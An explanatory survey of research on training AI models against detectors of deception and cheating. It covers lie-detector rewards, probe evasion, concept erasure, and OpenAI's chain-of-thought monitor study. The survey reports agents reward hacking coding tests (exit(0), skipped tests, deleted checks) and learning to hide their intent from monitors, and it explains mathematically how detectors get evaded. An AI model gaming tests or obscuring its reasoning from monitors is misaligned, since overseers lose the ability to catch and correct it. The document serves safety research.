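O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits this kind of knowledge but not traits such as toxicity, which require no precise information. They cite two other teams that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety fine-tuning, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. The two teams suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning, and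 a few examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave.

Deception would be harder still to filter out. Novels, histories, court reports and advice on avoiding fraud all describe it, and a model trained without them would know much less about people. Even without those texts, a model that can represent what someone believes and predict how a statement would change that belief has most of what it needs to deceive. Gradient routing would have a similar problem, because the weights that help a model lie also help it recognise lies. A tendency to deceive can also develop later, during reinforcement learning, which a filter on the pretraining data doesn't cover.

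Distillation might do better at removing a hidden trait. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, and the trigger never appears in the distillation data, a new student sees only good behaviour to copy. Lee speculates that distillation could in this way turn a model that only pretends to be well behaved into one that really is. Distillation wouldn't remove deception that appears in the teacher's ordinary outputs, since the student would learn that too. The student's starting weights may also matter. Lee cites research in which traits passed from teacher to student through apparently unrelated text, but only when the two had started from the same weights. UNDO's student begins as a damaged copy of its teacher, so a student with random weights may be the safer choice for removing a trait.

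## Why a penalty on detection can leave the behaviour in place

A trait like deception is hard to filter out, so a developer might instead build a detector that flags some of a model's deceptive answers during training, and penalise the model for each flag. But the model can avoid the penalty without becoming honest, by deceiving in ways the detector misses.

A penalty on detection that leaves the behaviour in place is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..." (quoted in Cundy and Gleave, 2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*). *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) gives an example from 1902, when the government of Hanoi paid citizens for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People began farming rats for their tails, and the number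 rose. A tail was decent evidence of one fewer rat until the payment gave people a reason to farm rats. Likewise, researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy on lies a model told when being caught had no consequences, and training against the detector can change which lies the model tells.

### Three responses to the penalty

Suppose that a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and that a detector flags cheating. Training can lower the number of flags in three ways:

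- The model stops cheating and writes a real solution.
- The model still cheats, but the cheating takes a different outward form. It may leave the plan out of its chain of thought, or use a trick the detector doesn't recognise.
- The model cheats with much the same text as before, but its internal signal changes, so that a probe on its activations no longer registers the cheating.

The detector goes quiet in all three cases, so its score can't show which one has happened.

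A two-number example shows how training can change the signal a probe reads without changing the behaviour. Suppose the activation vector is h = (h₁, h₂). The probe reads h₁, while the later layers use h₂ to determine whether the model cheats. In the original model both numbers are high whenever it is about to cheat, so the probe is accurate. If training pushes h₁ down and leaves h₂ alone, the probe no longer detects the cheating, but the model cheats as often as before. Real networks don't split this cleanly, and lowering the probe's score may also disturb the behaviour. But a probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use, as happened with the image models that counted objects.

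### A score as a reward, and a score with gradients

How easily the internal signal can change depends on how the detector's score enters the training. In reinforcement learning, the score is usually just part of the reward. The model writes an answer y, and each update changes the weights θ by an amount proportional to

(R(y) − R̄) · ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability the model gives to that answer, R(y) is the reward including any penalty, R̄ is the average reward and ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The detector could be a person or another company's model, because the formula uses only its verdict.

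A developer can instead add the score to the loss directly:

L = L_task + λ · D(h),

where D(h) is the probe's score for the activations h and λ is the weight of the penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to a single weight w is then λ · (∂D/∂h) · (∂h/∂w). For a linear probe, ∂D/∂h is the probe's own direction, so every update moves the activations away from exactly the direction that the probe reads. The model's wording need not change at all.

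Reinforcement learning does not use the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the activations. At any moment the model's weights are fixed, so the text determines the activations, and two answers to the same prompt can get different probe scores only if their wording differs. Training therefore favours some wordings over others. It may change the activations for a given text as a side effect, but no term in the update steers them away from the probe. Cundy and Gleave rule out evasion through changed activations by running their detector on the original model, whose activations for a given text stay the same however much the trained model changes. The trained model can then avoid detection only by writing something different.

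### When a lie pays

Cundy and Gleave assign a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. An undetected lie earns more than the truth because the rewards represent human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood to the truth when they don't notice it is false. If the detector flags an answer, a more careful and expensive rater checks it.

Suppose first that the detector catches each lie at random with probability t. The average reward for lying is

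2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns a higher average reward only when t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. By this calculation, even a poor detector is good enough, since one that catches half of all lies lowers the average reward for lying to 0.5.

False alarms don't lower an honest model's reward here, because the careful rater clears them. If the developer skipped that check and gave −1 to every flagged answer, a false alarm rate of f would lower the average reward for the truth to 1 − 2f. Lying would then earn a higher average reward than telling the truth whenever t was below (1 + 2f)/3, which is 40% when f is 10%.

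The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of randomness. Suppose there are a hundred equally common ways of lying in answer to a question, and the detector always catches 95 of them and always misses the other five. A model that picks among them at random gets an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.95 = −0.85, while a model that uses only the five gets 2 every time. Improving the detector until it catches 99 lowers the first figure to −0.97 and makes an undetected lie harder to find, but a model that has found the remaining one still gets 2.

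The outcome therefore depends on whether the detector's misses follow a pattern that the model can learn. If the misses come from noise unrelated to the answer, the calculation for random misses holds. Cundy and Gleave found that their detector relied somewhat on the syntax of the response, which a model can exploit by rephrasing.

### What the KL penalty changes

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning also includes a KL penalty, so it maximises

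J = E[R] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[R] is the average reward, π the trained model's probabilities, π₀ the reference model's and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the set of answer probabilities that makes J as large as possible, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving this equation for R and substituting the result into J gives

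J = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π = π*, so J is largest there.

Suppose the reference model tells the truth in 90% of its answers, tells lies the detector can catch in 9%, and tells lies the detector always misses in 1%. These shares are invented for illustration. With the same rewards as before, we get the best policy at β = 1 by multiplying the share of truthful answers by e, detectable lies by 1/e and undetectable lies by e², then rescaling the shares to total 100%. The table shows the resulting shares for several values of β.

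| Policy | Truth | Detectable lies | Undetectable lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 31% |
| β = 0.25 | 62.2% | 0.002% | 37.8% | under 0.01% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4% | almost none | 99.6% | almost none |

At β = 1, training reduces total lying from 10% to 4.2%. Detected lies fall further, to a seventh of their old share, because the detector's true positive rate drops from 90% to 31%, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. A developer who counted only flags would therefore overestimate the improvement. At β = 0.1, the model lies almost all the time and the detector flags almost nothing.

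The detector's average accuracy can't explain this. If it had still caught 90% of the reference model's lies, but with every lie equally likely to be caught, a lie would have earned −0.7 on average, and at β = 0.1 fewer than one answer in a hundred million would have been a lie.

The penalty works by putting a price on unusual behaviour. The KL divergence of a model that tells only undetectable lies is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. At β = 1 the model would pay 4.6 to earn one more unit of reward than the truth does, while at β = 0.1 it would pay only 0.46. Undetectable lies and the truth become equally common when

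β = 1 / ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ 0.22.

If undetectable lies made up one answer in a million instead of one in a hundred, this value would fall only to about 0.07. The benefit of rarity grows only with the logarithm of how rare the lies are, so it adds little when the KL penalty is weak.

A very strong penalty has a different drawback. It holds the model close to the reference model, which lies 10% of the time in this example. No value of β brings total lying below about 4%. The penalty is most useful when the reference model is already honest, and Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation towards an honest one.

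The same numbers also describe training with no KL penalty that stops early. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the share p of each kind of answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = p · (R − R̄),

where R is the reward for that kind of answer and R̄ is the current average over all answers. Biologists call this the replicator equation. Its solution after time t is proportional to the starting share times exp(R·t), which is the best policy above with t in place of 1/β. Read down the table, then, as a history of one training run. Detectable lies disappear first, and for a while the model really does become more honest. Undetectable lies grow the whole time, but from such a small share that they hardly show until later. Baker and colleagues saw a similar order when they trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, with improvement under light training and obfuscation under more.

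### Selection by rejection

Even without using the detector in the reward, a developer can select for lies it misses, for example by discarding every flagged answer and fine-tuning the model on the rest. If there are no false alarms, this filter removes nine out of ten of the reference model's lies, and 1.1% of the remaining answers are lies. This is an improvement, but the detector missed all the remaining lies, so running it again on the filtered data would find none.

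Filtering alone leaves the ratio of undetectable lies to true answers unchanged at 1 to 90. The lies spread only if something else favours them, such as raters who like their content. Suppose raters keep an undetected lie twice as often as a true answer, and the developer repeatedly trains a new model on the answers they keep. The ratio doubles each round. After seven rounds it is 128 to 90, so most of the model's answers are lies, even though no detector score was ever used in a reward.

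In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad. Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients and says this will end the optimisation pressure on it. Toad points out that there is still selection pressure, and Frog admits it.

Baker and colleagues raise the same worry about their own practice. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, they used a monitor to help find bugs in the training tasks that let the model cheat, and they patched those bugs rather than penalising the model for being flagged. But if developers patch only the bugs that a monitor helps them find, the remaining opportunities to cheat are the ones it misses, and training may push the model towards them. They had found no evidence of this effect and expected it to be very slight.

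The risk of selecting models with a detector grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a training method produces an undetectably dishonest model 1% of the time. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the best score has at most a 10% chance of releasing such a model, because the chance that the ten include one is no higher than that. Rejecting an occasional bad model this way is a far milder use of a detector than scoring millions of answers with it. The training at β = 0.1, by contrast, multiplied the odds of an undetectable lie against the truth by 22,000.

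Rejecting models that a detector flags is more likely to fail when honest models are rare. Suppose a training method produces an honest model 1% of the time, an undetectably dishonest one 1% of the time, and a detectably dishonest one the other 98% of the time. A developer who keeps retraining until the detector doesn't flag the model has a 50% chance of ending up with a dishonest one.

### "Never train on your detector"

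These arguments have led some people to a flat rule against training on a detector. In thezvi's version, a model produces output X by method M, and a developer examines M with technique T. The developer may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how anyone would find out that the model is misbehaving. thezvi traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

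The rule is appealing because training against a detector can make the detector unreliable. A model that stops being flagged may be honest or may be evading detection, and the developer can no longer rely on the detector to tell which. Baker and colleagues accept that leaving the chain of thought alone might mean releasing slightly weaker models or spending more to run them. They call this a *monitorability tax* and think it may be worth accepting. Following the rule doesn't guarantee that a detector will keep working, however. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, notes that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still leave its deception out of its reasoning.

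The counterargument is that honesty can be easier to find than evasion, so training may reach it first and stay there. thezvi partly agrees, writing that fooling the monitor is the optimal solution but harder to find than not trying to fool it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer the model has already produced. If a model produces an undetectable lie once in a million answers, and a training run samples 100,000 answers, there is only about a 10% chance of even one such lie appearing. The optimum from the earlier calculation is then out of reach in practice, whatever the value of β. Direct preference optimisation explores even less, because it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating its own. Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors produced both honest and evasive models. Honest models were more likely with less exploration, a more accurate detector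 or a stronger KL penalty.

Some newer evidence supports the reply. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) describes a monitor built from the internal activations of an early version of a coding model, without training on examples of the model's own cheating. The unchanged monitor could still detect reward hacking after reinforcement learning had made it more common. When Qu used the same representation to guide training, reward hacking fell and the rate of successful answers without hacking rose. The rise is more persuasive than the fall, because evasion could also reduce detected hacking, whereas a model that solves more tasks properly has probably moved towards the intended behaviour. Longer training might not have the same result.

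The reply is weaker when gradients flow through the detector, since the updates then don't depend on the model happening to sample an evasive output. It may also weaken as models improve. Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that their agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as they scaled up reinforcement learning. Training on a detector doesn't always produce evasion, but the rule against it still makes sense as a policy for a developer who has only one good detector and no independent way to check the result.

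It may also be possible to use a detector in training without rewarding the model for evading it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient routing to reinforcement learning. When a monitor detects a hack, the resulting update changes only a set of added weights, which the researchers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent reward hacks, including ones the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task.

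The lying example suggests why this might work. If a detected lie keeps its reward of 2 instead of getting −1, it gets the same reward as an undetected one. Training then makes both kinds more common but keeps their original ratio of 9 to 1, and most of what the model learns about how to lie goes into the weights that will be deleted. However, undetected lies will survive the deletion if they rely on a separate mechanism.

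### Which traits training spreads

So far we have treated each answer as either the truth or one of two kinds of lie, but training a real model also strengthens traits that affect many kinds of answer at once, and these can matter more than any single trick. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes.

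The replicator equation gives the simplest pressure of this kind. If a share p of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers earn R₁ on average while the others earn R₀, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

The trait becomes more common whenever answers that show it receive more reward than answers that don't, even if nobody meant to reward it. A penalty on detection lowers R₁, the reward for answers that show the trait, only to the extent that the detector catches them, so it has no effect on any part of the trait that the detector misses.

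Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task in equal amounts, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in just 1% of the training, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simpler mathematical model, proposes the same hypothesis. In that model, even a habit that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. The argument should apply to detectors as well, because if a developer uses the same detector for every task, avoiding it is rewarded on all of them.

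Alexander Meinke, one of van der Weij's co-authors, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. Such a model may see that it could write the expected test results straight into its program, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly. The penalty has stopped the behaviour in this case, and no test of the program would find anything wrong. But the model would cheat as soon as it expected the grader to be absent or easy to fool. The first of the three responses, stopping the behaviour, can therefore leave the reward seeking in place too.

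Meinke thinks today's models have largely converged on reward-seeking, but the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of the capability training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. It taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions leaned more towards what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seekers, but the two training runs differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

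## What a new classifier finds after the first has been defeated

When a detector stops flagging a model after training, researchers can check for evasion by training a new detector on the finished model. Language-processing researchers were already using this kind of test in 2018, when they were trying to keep programs that make decisions about people from relying on race or gender. Several methods seemed to work until tests with a second classifier showed otherwise.

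### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks on tweets. In each network, an encoder turned a tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector for a main task, such as predicting whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative. Another classifier, the *adversary*, predicted the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. Training adjusted the adversary to lower its own loss, L_adv, while it adjusted the encoder to lower

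L = L_task − λ · L_adv.

The encoder's loss therefore fell when the main task became easier or the adversary's task became harder. The adversary's accuracy settled at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing because the data were balanced.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. The new classifier had the same architecture and training data as the adversary. They did the same with encoders trained without an adversary. The table gives the new classifier's percentage accuracy. "Mention" is the task of predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user.

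| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the new classifier scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on a larger set of unseen tweets. Adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender. The adversary's score did not reflect this difference, because it was close to chance in both cases.

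The new classifier did better than the adversary, though it was no more powerful, probably because it learned from an encoder that no longer changed. Whenever the adversary learned to use a cue, the encoder changed to make that cue less useful, so the adversary was always fitted to a slightly outdated encoder. A detector that stays fixed throughout training should be even easier to defeat than the adversary, because it never adapts.

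Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. These changes helped only somewhat, and no setting removed all the attributes. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the network could not learn the main task.

### Gender in debiased word embeddings

A *word embedding* gives each word a vector, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods of reducing this bias. One set the gender component of gender-neutral words to zero. The other trained a new embedding that concentrated gender information in a single coordinate, which users could drop.

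Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a new classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the rest. It predicted the gender each word was originally biased toward with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with about 98% in the untreated embeddings. When they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using gender labels, the clusters matched the original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy after the first method and 85.6% after the second.

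Both methods left most of the distances between ordinary words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Some of the remaining gender signal cannot be removed without losing part of what the words mean, since the most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding".

### Iterative nullspace projection

The line from "he" to "she" is only one of many directions that carry information about gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, which finds such directions from data. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the classifier's direction from every vector, as in inference-time ablation. That classifier can no longer predict gender from the vectors, so the method trains a new one on what is left, removes its direction too,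 and repeats until no new linear classifier does better than chance.

Removing ten directions found this way lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 54.4%, while removing ten directions that people had chosen lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

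Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, and it did no better than chance. Anyone who repeated only Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 test would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

### Equal means and LEACE

Iterative projection can also remove far more than it needs to. When researchers used it to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model from Google, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, achieved complete linear erasure by removing 17 dimensions.

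Their method relies on a theorem about linear classifiers, which give each vector x a score w·x + b. No linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The theorem covers any loss that is convex in the score (its graph never bends downwards), including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe.

Equal means are sufficient because the loss is a convex function of the score, and the average of a convex function is never lower than the function's value at the average. A classifier's average loss on a class is therefore at least the loss it would have if every member got the class's average score. That average score is w·m + b, where m is the class mean. If all classes have the same m, they have the same average score, and a constant guess of that score does at least as well as the classifier.

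LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − t(x) · d,

where d is the difference between the class means and t(x) is a linear score that averages zero overall and is exactly 1 higher, on average, in one class than in the other. Subtracting t(x)·d therefore closes the gap between the means. Many scores would do this, and LEACE uses the one with the smallest variance. After LEACE erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender, while its accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

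The theorem concerns average loss, but people usually judge a detector by other measures. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, linear scores can still rank examples usefully when the means are equal. Suppose an activation is always 0 for honest answers, while for lies it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from it. But flagging every value below −0.5 would catch 90% of the lies with no false alarms.

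### The exclusive-or example

A nonlinear classifier can also easily detect a concept that a fitted linear classifier cannot. For example, suppose two coordinates, a and b, are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called *exclusive or*.

| a | b | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

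The mean of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (½, ½), and so is the mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the theorem, the best that logistic regression can do is give every point a probability of one half. Yet the formula a + b − 2ab gives the concept exactly every time. (Someone who drew a line by hand could get three of the four points right, for example by guessing 1 whenever a + b is above ½, but minimising cross-entropy doesn't lead to that line.)

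The linear classifier fails because it can't compute the product ab. A later layer of a neural network can compute such products, so it can make a concept readable to linear probes again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports such a case. The researchers used LEACE after one block of the network to erase a measure of how spread out an astronomical object is. A new linear probe at that point explained none of the variation in the measure, but a new probe immediately after the next attention step explained 90.9% of it, compared with 91.2% in the untouched network.

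To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each step to activations that the earlier steps have changed. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions had no effect, so the model must have relied on linear information about parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

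### Detectors fitted afresh

A detector's failure after training is therefore weak evidence of removal until someone has fitted independent detectors to the trained model. If a new detector succeeds on unseen examples, the information is still there, although the model may not be using it, as with the probes on unlearned code models. A failure by the new detector rules out only the kinds of pattern it could have learned.

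Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that one detector can miss a feature that another still finds. They trained a small network to reproduce 16 input features, then trained it to stop reporting one of them. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank an input with the feature above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. When training could change the whole network, a new linear probe's score fell from 0.87 to 0.51, while a more flexible detector built from decision trees fell from 0.93 to 0.72. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced the second detector's score to 0.50, so the remaining signal was real but very faint.

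More flexible detectors also miss some concepts. If we add a third independent coordinate, c, to the exclusive-or example and define the concept as 1 when an odd number of the three coordinates are 1, the products ab, ac and bc each average ¼ in both classes. A detector that fits weights to the coordinates and these products therefore learns nothing, but adding the product abc makes it perfect. With 20 coordinates, a detector would have to combine all 20, because any 19 of them carry no information about the concept.

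Something similar happens with real data. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) used kernels, which let a linear method work with nonlinear combinations of the coordinates. The method could hide gender from a classifier with the same kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that protecting a vector against every nonlinear detector without damaging the vector requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical detector would find it.

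In practice, a detector may not need to be that powerful. If it can learn any pattern that the rest of the network could use, its failure to find a concept is good evidence that the network can't use that concept either. A linear probe in an early layer falls far short of this standard, because many nonlinear layers follow it.

In a stronger, more recent test on language models, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied, including two that fine-tune the language model itself. They say this happened because those methods missed nonlinear links between the vectors and the attributes, and they designed their own method to remove such links.

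Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erase a concept by repeatedly shifting the vectors to make a small neural network worse at predicting it. Every eight rounds, they discard that network and train another from scratch, because a new one can find information that the old one no longer detects. They tested the method on 13 language models.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce vectors that are statistically independent of the concept but keep all other information. They prove that the erasure is perfect if training fully achieves both aims, but in practice it may not. On biographies represented by DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a new classifier predicted gender with about 57% accuracy, close to chance, while another predicted profession with 76% accuracy.

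All three new methods edit vectors taken from a language model and leave its weights unchanged. They show how hard it is to hide a concept from new detectors, but not how often ordinary training removes a concept.

Testing for a trait such as deception is also difficult because labels are hard to get. Elazar and Goldberg had labels for race, gender and age that didn't depend on their adversary. To train a new lie detector, a developer needs the trained model's answers and an independent way to know which are lies, such as asking questions whose correct answers are known. The old detector's outputs can't serve as labels, because the new detector would learn to miss the same lies.

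## Reinforcement learning against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning

In coding tasks, a program can check whether a model tampered with the tests it was supposed to pass, which gives labels that don't depend on the detector. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used such tasks to study a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

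### Two hacks in a frontier training run

They first ran the monitor without any penalty while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. In each task, the model worked as an agent and had to add a feature to a collection of code files so that all the unit tests passed. Unit tests are short programs that check whether code does what it should. The agent alternated between writing out its reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

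The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming than the agent and had no special training for the task. It was prompted to check whether the agent had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded part of the program to pass them. One version of the monitor received everything the agent wrote, while another received only the agent's actions and final output.

During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One called exit(0) to end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing framework skip tests. Baker and colleagues could find both hacks afterwards with simple text searches, so they could measure what percentage each monitor had caught.

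| Monitor | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, actions and reasoning | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and reasoning | 17 | 6 | 12 |

The reasoning helped so much because the agent often stated its plan, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". The text searches confirmed a similar share of the cases GPT-4o flagged with the reasoning (77%) and without it (81%), so the extra detections did not come from flagging everything. Some of the unconfirmed cases were probably other hacks that the searches didn't cover. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so its low score may partly reflect trouble with long instructions.

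The 95% applies only to these two hacks. The monitor also caught rarer ones, such as decompiling a reference solution left in the task by mistake, but Baker and colleagues had no labels for measuring how many of those it missed. In two of its failures on the widespread hacks, the monitor correctly identified what the agent had done but misclassified it. In one of these, the agent had also written some correct code, and the monitor seems to have classified the whole solution as genuine.

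### The monitor in the reward

For the penalty experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on tasks that made cheating easy. The agent could edit the tests, although its prompt included an instruction not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent had left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it saw only the reasoning. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more often, and halfway through, the monitor was catching almost all of it. The agent had become more open about its plans, so the unchanged monitor caught a larger share of the cheating.

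In a second run, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. This agent cheated less than the first one and solved more tasks without cheating. But it still cheated often, and the monitor's true positive rate fell to nearly zero.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example from each run. The agent trained without the penalty wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so. The agent trained with the penalty rambled about where a counter might be increasing by mistake, then replaced the failing check with a line that does nothing. The last line of its reasoning did mention adapting the test as an alternative to fixing the code, so a stricter monitor might have caught it.

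The fall to nearly zero also depends on the monitor not seeing the model's actions. Anyone who looked at the edited file would have noticed the missing check. Baker and colleagues hid the actions to isolate the effect on the reasoning, and they say that hacks this simple were possible only because of that choice. More complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without planning them in writing. However, in the frontier run, the monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the instances of two very simple hacks, so actions are not a dependable substitute for informative reasoning.

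The improvement in behaviour is also less certain than it looks, because an agent that hardcoded the expected answers without touching the tests would count as having solved the task. Baker and colleagues found by inspection that editing the tests was the hack the agent learned most easily, but they didn't measure how often it used others. Some of the apparent gain in honest solutions could come from the agent switching to a different hack.

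### The early phase, and rejecting flagged solutions

Baker and colleagues compared the agent trained with the penalty to one trained without it. The second agent kept producing solutions to a task until the monitor behind the penalty accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalized agent found more genuine solutions than this filtered agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalized agent's rate of cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low.

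Filtering had a different problem. By the middle of training, the agent trained without the penalty often failed in 32 tries to produce anything the monitor would accept. If the monitor rejected each try independently with a probability of 90%, it would reject all 32 only 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 98%, it would do so about half the time. So on many tasks, nearly every solution the agent wrote must have been an openly planned hack. Filtering also takes up to 32 times as much computing, and it lets through whatever the monitor misses, as in the earlier example of discarding flagged lies. But it doesn't change the weights, so the agent's reasoning remains as informative as before.

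Filtering made almost no difference for the agent trained with the penalty, because the monitor nearly always accepted the agent's first solution, even when the agent had cheated.

A developer using the penalty would need to stop before the cheating begins to rise, but couldn't identify that point with the monitor alone. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they had a measure of cheating that didn't rely on the monitor. OpenAI therefore advises developers against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models, and suggests having a separate model write a cleaned-up summary if users are to see it. Weak pressure may do little harm, since OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it expects a loss under enough pressure.

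### Penalties on the output alone

One way to follow this advice is to show the monitor only the model's output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) finds that training against such a monitor can still change the model's reasoning, and describes two ways this can happen.

The first is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

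The second follows from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Suppose an answer consists of reasoning c followed by an output o. The model's probability for the whole answer is π(c) · π(o | c), so the update from before becomes

(R(o) − R̄) · [∇ log π(c) + ∇ log π(o | c)].

The reward R depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms, so it also changes how likely the reasoning is. Suppose the output triggers the monitor 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions a hack and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the penalty is 1, reasoning that mentions a hack receives an average penalty 0.4 higher. Training will therefore make such reasoning rarer, although the monitor never reads it.

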